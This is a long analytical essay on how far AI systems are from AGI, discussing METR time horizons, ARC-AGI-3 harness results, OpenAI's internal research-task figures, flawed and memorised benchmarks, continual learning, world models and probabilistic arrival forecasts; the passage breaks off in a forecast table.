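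When Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, reached a horizon of 16 hours at 50 per cent success, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that most employees who succeeded only half the time would be dismissed. The model's horizon at 80 per cent success was only about 4 hours, according to the chart reproduced by Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Those two figures fit the curve above with $b = 1$, which makes the odds of success $h/t$. On that curve, Mythos would succeed 95 per cent of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes, and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. METR had no measurements at those levels, and the true figures could be quite different, but the calculation gives an idea of how much the choice of 50 per cent matters.

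The horizons are also imprecise. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, another model from early 2026, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The range was wide because there were too few tasks that the newest models failed. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* had counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Estimates also depend on which tasks are chosen. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied the same idea to another collection of tasks and got 38 hours for Opus 4.6, with a doubling time of 4.8 months.

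The differences between the tasks and real work are a bigger problem than imprecision. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin reviews the differences that METR itself had listed for its original tasks. A program had to be able to score every task, which left little room for judgement. No task involved working with or against another agent, few required economical use of something scarce, and very few punished a single mistake severely. Witkin also considers the sample of human testers too small and too biased to establish how long the tasks take people.

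METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, partly to meet such criticism. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving on such tasks too, but they are clearly further behind on them than on coding.

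### Extending the trend

Suppose someone wants to know when an agent could do a year of skilled work, taken as 2,000 hours, at the 50 per cent level. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2\frac{2000}{27} \approx 6.2$$

and at 3.6 months each they take about 22 months, which leads to September 2028. With the doubling time from the WeirdML tasks the date is the middle of 2029, and with METR's older figure of 196 days it is early 2030. Even the slowest of these is well within a decade, so anyone who expects a much later date has to reject something other than the exact rate.

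The trend might not last, because it has depended on rapidly growing amounts of computing, and companies can't increase their spending at that rate forever. It might also speed up if AI systems do more of the research. METR concluded on 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic was already very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

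A second assumption is that a year-long task differs from a 27-hour one only in length. Most year-long jobs involve colleagues, changing instructions and mistakes that nobody notices for months, and METR's tasks largely leave these out. Testing the assumption directly, say by timing two people on each of fifty year-long tasks, would take a hundred person-years of skilled work, and the models would have changed long before the testers finished.

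The extrapolation also covers only software and related research. Even if it is exactly right, it predicts when AI will have abilities in those areas, not when AGI will arrive.

### Unfamiliar games

A system might do well on software tasks because it has seen so much software. François Chollet's ARC-AGI-3 is meant to remove that advantage. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. Before releasing the test, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tried the games on about 500 members of the public who weren't selected for skill at puzzles. People could solve every game. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system loses points if it needs more actions than that, so it can't get a high score by trying everything.

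ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports early scores on the test of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8 per cent. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the same standard harness, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that used OpenAI's own method of keeping the model's reasoning.

OpenAI had found the reason for the gap in July, while trying to understand why Sol did so badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. It also dropped the oldest part of the game's record once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the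 reasoning and had the model summarise old material instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives results for both harnesses at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness (%) | Harness that keeps reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
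| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

The setting hardly matters when Astra can keep its reasoning, but it matters a great deal in the standard harness, apparently because the model has to work so much out again on every turn from the notes it chose to keep. The human testers had no scratch pad, but they could remember their plans, and a person who forgot theirs after every move would also play badly. So 99.9 per cent seems the fairer measure of what the whole system can do. ARC Prize reports both scores and thinks a future AGI should manage in the standard harness too. Even the lower score is above OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average human tester, although that estimate is for the public games and Astra's score is for a set that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

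With its reasoning kept, Astra at the maximum setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. Astra's notes contained a compact shorthand it had made up to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make next. This is good evidence that the model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar world.

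When it launched the test, ARC Prize said that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this after Astra's result. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every game has a fixed goal. Nurses and managers can rarely count on either. OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after Astra's launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, so it helps that ARC Prize ran these tests itself.

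### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Games and timed tasks are substitutes for work, but OpenAI has also published figures on the tasks its own researchers give to agents. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents working without help completed an estimated 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. An earlier report, which OpenAI published under the same main title in September, found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

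Success varies a lot with the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. An agent that can do half of a job's tasks may be very useful, but someone still has to check which tasks it completed correctly and do the rest.

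Fitting METR's curve to these figures makes them easier to compare with METR's horizons. The curve for each month passes through two points, one for each group of tasks, with the groups treated as lasting about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
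| Task length at 50% success, from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success, from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete with 50 per cent success grew by a factor of about 2.6 in seven months, doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months but still very fast. At 80 per cent success, the length hardly grew. The 80 per cent figures lie well outside the range of the data, so they are only rough, but Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's fuller records. He estimates that agents are 80 per cent reliable on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.

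Part of this gap may come from whose working time each estimate uses. METR's testers are skilled but often new to the problem, and Naam notes that a specialist might finish up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code well, that could explain most of the difference between METR's 27 hours and the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table. It would not explain why reliability on short tasks improved so little. An agent may fail a ten-minute task because the request was ambiguous or because it needed to know something about the project that nobody had written down, and a longer time horizon doesn't fix either problem.

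The record has its own weaknesses. An AI classifier decides whether each task succeeded, and the length of a task is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. OpenAI's September analysis also left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers choose to hand over. The success rate will rise if researchers learn what agents are good at and choose suitable tasks, but fall if they grow more ambitious.

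OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind recent models had come from. For Astra, the researchers on the first stage of training credited all of them to people. For its November successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers on the later stages still credited people with every idea they named. Some complained that agents lack research taste and produce poor work that needs close checking. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

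### Proofs of old problems

In mathematics, AI systems have gone well beyond what any benchmark tests. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, open since the 1970s, which states that every network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September.

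These results show that language models can do more than repeat what people have already written, contrary to a common claim. Mathematicians had tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 150 years, so no model could have found a finished proof in its training data. A proof may still combine known techniques, as most human proofs do, but someone or something had to find a combination that every previous expert had missed.

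The proofs are less informative about general ability, partly because of how mathematics works. Suppose a single attempt at a hard problem has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, and a computer can recognise a correct proof without error. Five thousand independent attempts will then contain at least one success with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{5000} \approx 0.993$$

and the thousands of failures cost only computing time. (The figures are invented.) A system can therefore be very unreliable on each attempt and extremely reliable overall. The same trick doesn't work for running a shop or treating a patient, because no program can pick out the one good decision, and the bad ones have consequences.

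It is also hard to work out a success rate from a list of famous proofs, because companies announce the problems their models solve and outsiders don't know how many others the models failed to solve. We also can't tell from the Riemann result how much Claude contributed and how much Alpöge did. But even a low success rate on problems no one else had solved would be remarkable, and a few years ago many people would have taken any one of these proofs as a sign that AGI had arrived. A machine can do very hard things and still fail at easier ones, as Astra's office scores showed. OpenAI's agents likewise fail to launch a training run about two times in three.

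### Flawed tests, memorised answers and Goodhart's law

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of AI programming. It has 500 problems taken from real open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of a fault, and has to write a fix that passes hidden tests. Sawers (2026) reported in *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* that OpenAI gave up the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that one of its models kept failing and found that 82 of them (59.4 per cent) were flawed. Many had tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring a function name that was not in the description. OpenAI also found that leading models had memorised some of the original fixes, which were on the public internet.

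The two faults distort scores in opposite directions. A flawed test makes a good model look worse, and a memorised fix makes any model look better. If those 82 problems are unsolvable as described, an honest model could score at most about 84 per cent:

$$\frac{500 - 82}{500} = 0.836$$

A score well above that would reflect memory, or lucky guesses about what the tests required, rather than better programming. So the last few points on a benchmark that models have nearly solved may not measure the intended ability at all. However, the audit covered only problems that a model had trouble with, so its finding that 59.4 per cent were faulty does not apply to the whole benchmark.

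Contamination occurs when test material gets into the training data, and one form of it is memorised answers. Memorisation can't explain proofs that nobody had written before, or much of OpenAI's research record, since the requests were new when researchers made them. Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 is also fairly safe from contamination, because ARC Prize withholds the games used for the main score. METR's horizons are more exposed, since a model may have seen solutions to very similar software problems. Memory is less help, though, with a task that takes a person 27 hours than with a small bug fix.

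A broader worry is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the tasks in the crucial range were mostly cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning engineering, which companies already train their models to do for commercial reasons. The horizon can therefore grow faster than general ability without anyone cheating. Epoch AI, a research group, found evidence of this pattern when it looked for acceleration across several measures of AI progress. The three that had sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

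This is a serious objection to using METR's horizons to measure the distance to AGI. It also applies to ARC-AGI-3 to some degree, because companies can practise on the 25 public games and invent more like them. The mathematical proofs are still genuine, but progress in mathematics may be a poor guide to fields that companies can't train on so easily. The objection applies least to the research record, because an agent trained specifically to do research tasks at OpenAI would still be better at those tasks, and many people worry about that ability in its own right. The objections to that record concern the choice of tasks and the way OpenAI scores them, and an outside audit could settle much of the dispute.

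### A distance without a unit

Even with perfect tests, the distance left would be hard to measure. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale on which each extra point represents the same improvement in ability, as each extra degree Celsius represents the same increase in temperature. Scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. The rise from 0.43 to 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect an enormous leap in ability, or the earlier models may have been close to some threshold that the test couldn't register.

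Time horizons have a proper unit, hours of human labour, but equal steps in labour may not be equal steps in ability. A person who can do a good day's programming can usually do a good month's, by taking notes, checking earlier work and carrying on the next day. If agents learn to do the same, their horizon could jump from days to years with only a modest improvement in ability. If they can't, because small errors accumulate faster than they can find them, the horizon could stop growing while their scores on shorter tasks continue to rise. The straight-line projection, which reaches a year of work by September 2028, falls between these two outcomes, and the measurements so far don't rule out either.

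## Whether current methods lack something essential

Researchers disagree about whether AI agents will progress to longer and more varied work or stall because they lack some essential ability. They also disagree about why systems that can prove old conjectures still fail at things people find easy, such as remembering a correction from a week ago.

### Three positions

Some think that scaling, or building models with more data and computing power, will be enough if it includes more training on tasks. The leading companies are betting that training models on millions of tasks with checkable answers will produce general skills, such as working for weeks on an open-ended problem despite mistakes. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, describes this bet in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* and doubts it will work. Greg Brockman of OpenAI told an interviewer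 earlier in 2026 that AGI was clearly coming "within the next couple years", though with uneven abilities, according to R&D World.

Others expect that AGI needs one or two new ideas. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, says the age of scaling lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that research matters most again, "just with big computers". Sam Altman's position is less clear. He now bets that someone will find a network design that improves on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as much as the transformer improved on its predecessor. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as a retreat, because Altman had said some fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But in the remarks Marcus quotes, Altman says only that such a design exists to be found, not that AGI depends on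 it.

The third position is that large language models are the wrong foundation. Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build an alternative. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." Marcus wants hybrid systems whose parts work in different ways, as he thinks the parts of the mind do. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, became famous for arguing that general methods using enormous computing power beat methods built on human knowledge, but he has publicly sided with Marcus on the limits of language models.

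The last two positions overlap more than the rhetoric suggests. LeCun's alternative is still a neural network trained on a lot of data, so it could be described as either a new foundation or a modest addition to existing methods. Which description we choose matters because AGI counts as near if modest additions to existing methods would produce it within about a decade.

### What researchers said in 2025

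The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed researchers and published the results in March 2025. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60 per cent thought human-like reasoning would need symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and symbols.

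The survey had 475 respondents. About 67 per cent worked in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, a fifth were students, and 53 per cent were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31 per cent answered those on AI with a physical body. If the same share answered the AGI question, the 76 per cent would be about 112 people out of 147. People with strong views may also have been more likely to answer.

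A bigger problem with the wording is that "unlikely" would have been the answer both of someone who expected a single new idea to produce AGI within two years and of someone who thought the field had been taking the wrong approach since 2012. The result is good evidence that few of these researchers thought scaling alone would be enough, but we can learn little from it about how many thought AGI was far away. They also answered before most of the progress in agents.

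No later survey seems to have repeated the question. The closest equivalent is a report by a 12-person panel that Stanford University convenes every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the panel's view that scaling drove the main advances since 2021 but is running short of new, high-quality data and affordable computing. The panel expects the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and giving models more time to reason.

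### Learning on the job

Continual learning means improving through experience without losing what one already knew. Nick Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant, highly educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job" (The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*). An accountant who learns in March that one client reports sales in thousands will remember in April, but a model given the same correction will repeat the mistake in its next session unless its harness has saved a note.

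Developers can't simply keep training a model while it is in use. A network stores everything it has learned in the same set of numbers, so adjusting them for a new task also disturbs old abilities. Researchers described this "catastrophic forgetting" in 1989, and it still affects large models. Companies therefore freeze a model's numbers before release and rely on notes, searchable databases and long context windows (the text a model can take in at once). Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that brains seem to avoid the problem by dividing the work: the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and mostly apart from one another, while the cortex changes slowly. Google has tried something closer to this arrangement in a design called Titans, in which a small memory module keeps adjusting itself in response to surprising input while the main network stays fixed.

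Optimists reply that notes and context may be enough. New employees often take six months to become useful, and a model might fit six months of experience into a large enough context window. Patel answers that a record that only grows will become unmanageable, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them generalise. He also points out that 30 to 50 per cent of a laboratory's computing goes to serving users, and the model learns nothing from it.

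Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, measured how much present systems learn this way. In one test, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with confusing labels, where some prices are in dollars and others in cents. An agent that works out these conventions early needs fewer searches later. Halfway through, the database changes, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Each system also does the questions without any memory of earlier ones, which gives a measure of learning:

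$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

Agents do learn from experience, but even the best one achieved only 25.4 per cent of the possible improvement, averaged over six kinds of task. It was an ordinary Claude model that kept the whole history in its context, and it beat systems with specially designed memories. Agents often kept an early mistaken belief after feedback had shown it was wrong. The models date from early 2026 or before.

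A newer and larger test, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), has 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. In one, an agent reviews fixes to a chip design, then has to reuse its findings to diagnose a bug, patch the design, check its security and write a notice for customers. The best system, which ran Anthropic's Opus 5, cleared 47.7 per cent of levels and finished 23.3 per cent of tasks. This sounds worse than it is, because failing one level ends the task and the remaining levels count as failures. An agent with a steady three-in-four chance of passing each level it reached would finish

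$$0.75^5 \approx 0.24$$

of the tasks and clear about 46 per cent of the levels, which is close to the actual result. Each level also has about 27 requirements on average, and the agent must meet all of them. The headline score therefore mixes how well an agent learns with how good it was to begin with.

A longer version of the gain measure could settle whether agents learn on the job as well as people do. An employer could run an agent in a real job for six months, then compare it with a fresh copy of the same model. If the experienced agent outperformed the fresh copy by as much as an experienced employee outperforms a new recruit, the gap would be closed, whether the agent's learning was stored in the network or in its notes.

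### Cases unlike the training data

Generalisation means doing well on cases that differ from the training examples. Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks do this unreliably. In one of his early demonstrations, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it odd numbers, it still produced a 0 at the end, because no training example had ended in 1. A person shown the same examples would probably have guessed that the rule was to copy.

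Today's language models copy odd numbers without trouble. Marcus replies that the same weakness still appears on requests further from the training data, and his examples include image models that produce five hands when asked for three. On this view, companies have widened the training data so that fewer requests fall outside it, but they haven't fixed the weakness.

Patel has better evidence for this than the drawing mistakes. A computer can check whether an online order went through as easily as whether a program runs, yet models have improved much more slowly at using websites than at coding. He thinks this is because a thousand copies of an agent can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand bots practising on its checkout page. If skill at coding carried over freely to other work, the lack of practice would matter less. Patel expects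 simulated websites to solve this problem. But nobody can build a cheap simulator for winning an election or starting a rocket company, and each attempt may take years to produce results.

The new mathematical proofs and Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games are strong evidence against the claim that current methods lack something essential. But both come from areas with exact rules and reliable feedback, so we can't infer much from them about elections.

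Outsiders can't resolve this by inventing harder questions, because they don't know what a company trained its model on. A developer could resolve it by removing an entire subject, say organic chemistry or contract law, from the training data, and then giving the finished model a textbook and some exercises. If the model reached a good student's level in several such subjects, Marcus's objection would be much weaker. If it failed in all of them while doing well in subjects it had trained on, he would be right about an important limitation.

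### A model of the physical world

A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict the results of its actions. People use one when they see that a glass is too near the edge of a table. Language models can't drive a car, even though they have been trained on many driving manuals. LeCun thinks systems trained mainly on text will never acquire a good world model, since writers leave out what every reader already knows. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that video has a similar limitation, because passive watching doesn't teach a system how to act.

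LeCun proposes a design called Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). It predicts abstract representations of video rather than individual pixels, so that it doesn't waste computation on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

1. One part of the network turns the present scene into a short summary.
2. Another part predicts the summary of the next scene, given an action.
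3. Training compares the prediction with the summary of what really happened, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

Training has to keep the model from giving every scene the same summary, because its predictions would then always be correct but useless. With a working predictor, a robot can try out actions in simulation before moving. A robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. So far, this kind of planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

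In a March 2026 paper, LeCun and two colleagues proposed combining learning by observation with learning by trial and error, using a controller that selects which to use at a given time (The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own*). They argue that a system can't distinguish causes from correlations by observation alone, and would need far too many trials to learn only by trial and error.

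That is a reasonable explanation for why robots lag, but it gives less support to the claim that language models are a dead end. The notes Astra kept while playing unfamiliar games were already a simple kind of world model. Google DeepMind is also building world models, so a company that now relies on language models could add one. AAAI's chapter is largely positive about robots, but it concludes that embodiment is not strictly necessary for learning about causes.

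A fair test would put robots in unfamiliar kitchens and ask them to do chores they had never practised. If robots run by language models did as well as people, LeCun would be wrong about the limits of text-based training. If only JEPA-style systems managed it after similar amounts of training, he would be right, at least about physical work. But much of the cognitive work in the definition of AGI is desk work, and the test would not show whether a language model needs anything more to do that.

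### Learning from few examples

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gets from a given amount of data. Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a person hears and reads about 200 million words by adulthood, while a leading model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. The model's total is somewhere between fifty thousand and a few million times the person's.

Patel disputes the common reply that evolution trained us in advance, arguing that the genome is only about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold a trained network, which takes up terabytes. Evolution may have given people a good way of learning, but they acquire most of their knowledge during their lives. Another reply is that children also take in huge amounts of data through their eyes and ears, but people born blind or deaf receive much less of it and are just as intelligent.

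A third reply is that bigger models learn more from each example. Patel tests it with a formula that researchers at DeepMind fitted to many training runs in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's error in predicting text, $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the network and $D$ is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants, with $\alpha$ about 0.34 and $\beta$ about 0.28. An infinitely large network would make the middle term zero. For a network that started with the most economical balance of size and data, this would reduce the data needed for the same error by a factor of

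$$\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} = \left(1 + \frac{0.28}{0.34}\right)^{1/0.28} \approx 8.5$$

Patel rounds this to 10. Both figures are far smaller than a gap of fifty thousand or more, so size alone won't close it. But the formula describes one way of training one kind of network, and a better method could have quite different constants.

Driving is the usual example of people learning from less experience than machines need. A teenager learns in about 20 hours, although *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a forum post, objects that this practice builds on many years of earlier experience. Patel says that even if we count all 16 years of life, self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand to ten thousand times as much experience. That seems too high for real driving alone. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, and at 20 miles an hour Waymo's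 200 million miles would take about 10 million hours. The gap is still large, at roughly a hundredfold, but reaching Patel's figure requires counting simulated miles too.

It isn't clear how much poor sample efficiency in training matters. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, while users notice how fast a model learns within a session. Models seem to learn much more efficiently within a session, as Astra's play in new games showed. Poor sample efficiency does the most harm where examples are scarce, as when a model has to learn the habits of a particular office. A system that needs thousands of examples of each lesson can't learn much on the job, so poor sample efficiency and the lack of continual learning may be largely the same problem.

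People can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. If a model could do the same after an afternoon's practice, and could also learn a new trade from a few dozen worked examples, few people would still worry about how much text its training had required.

### The record of both sides

In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that everyone knows an object on a table will move if you push the table, but that no model trained on text would learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. In the summer of 2026, Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* compared the best AI score on the ARC-AGI puzzles, 30.2 per cent as of 24 July, with nearly 100 per cent for people. Six weeks later, Astra scored more than twice that 30.2 per cent.

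The enthusiasts' record is no better. In the late 1950s *The New York Times* described the perceptron, an early neural network, as the embryo of a computer that would "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Altman promoted GPT-5 for years, and Marcus correctly predicted it would disappoint. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, it appears unsolved, judging by the published tests. Musk and Altman have since announced that the singularity, the point at which humans can no longer predict or control AI progress, is already here.

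Sceptics have always been right that the latest system wasn't AGI, but this was easy to predict because a single missing ability is enough to make it true. They have done much worse when predicting that networks would never manage a particular task. A failure in today's models and a chief executive's announcement are therefore both weak evidence about whether current methods have a permanent limit.

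### How long a missing idea takes

Suppose the sceptics are right that something essential is missing. The field may need one idea or several, and nobody knows how often such ideas arrive. If they come independently at a steady average rate, with $\lambda$ expected in ten years, the chance of getting at least $k$ of them in that time is

$$P = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{i}}{i!}$$

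The table applies this to some invented rates.

| Average time between ideas | One idea needed | Two needed | Three needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 39% | 9% | 1% |
| 10 years | 63% | 26% | 8% |
| 5 years | 86% | 59% | 32% |

That current methods lack something essential is the assumption in all nine cases, but the chance of filling the gap within a decade ranges from 1 to 86 per cent. History doesn't narrow the range much. Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting for 37 years without solving it, but language models went from poor arithmetic to research mathematics in about four years, largely because developers added reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A new idea may also turn out to be unnecessary if notes and long contexts can substitute well enough for continual learning.

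AI itself may change the rate. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI could match people at AI research while still generalising worse and needing more data, because it would think faster and have more copies working in parallel. Patel describes the companies' plan as automating research first, then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. The plan could fail if finding the missing idea requires the ability that AI lacks. OpenAI's researchers still credit people with nearly all the main ideas behind its recent models, so AI has so far helped mostly to carry ideas out. That help speeds up the search for a missing idea only to the extent that the time goes into testing ideas rather than having them.

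## How uncertain the arrival date is in both directions

If the chance of finding the missing ideas within a decade could be anywhere from 1 to 86 per cent, nobody can name a year for AGI with confidence. A forecaster can instead give an arrival distribution, which assigns probabilities to the dates when people might build AGI and to the possibility that they never do. Two people may both name 2045 yet give very different odds of AGI in the next five years, because one is fairly sure of the date and the other is almost guessing.

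### The share for "never"

We can write an arrival distribution as

$$P(T \le t) = (1-q)\,G(t)$$

where $T$ is the year AGI arrives and $q$ is the probability that nobody ever builds it. $G(t)$ is the chance that AGI has arrived by year $t$, assuming that it arrives at some point. The share for never has to cover the possibility that people can't build AGI, which deserves a few per cent on the strength of Landgrebe and Smith's arguments. It also covers a permanent decision not to build AGI, and a catastrophe that ends the research.

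Even a small $q$ makes the average arrival date useless, because a 1 per cent chance of waiting forever makes the average wait infinite. The median, the date by which the probability reaches one half, still exists if $q$ is below a half. Forecasters therefore usually quote medians, but they often quote the median of $G$ and so assume that AGI will come.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. A commercial system counts as AGI if it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much to run as human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree,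 before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065.

People tend to remember only the 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean commentary on AI forecasts, gives it as the panel's median with no mention of the condition. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The panel's probability therefore reaches one half only in about 2057. (This is rough, because it multiplies medians of separate answers.)

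### Forecasts from 2026

Users of Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026 they gave it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. Their median forecast had once been 50 years away.

AI Impacts published its survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the progress in agents. Only 10 per cent of those invited replied, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results. The sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its respondents.

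Other forecasters build models, the simplest of which extend one trend until it reaches a level that seems to require AGI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) does this with the revenue of the leading AI companies, which was about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. However, nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI, and revenue trends change often. An older method estimates how much computing the human brain does and predicts AGI for the year when developers can afford that much.

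The same group's main model originally used METR's time horizons to predict when an "automated coder" would arrive, meaning an AI so capable that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged two large weaknesses in this approach in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They could not tell what time horizon such a system would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how sharply the trend would bend upwards. They now prefer to extrapolate from estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. In November, the group used METR's findings about Anthropic to produce a far more dramatic forecast, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail.

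| Forecast | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, February 2026 | AGI under the site's four conditions | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
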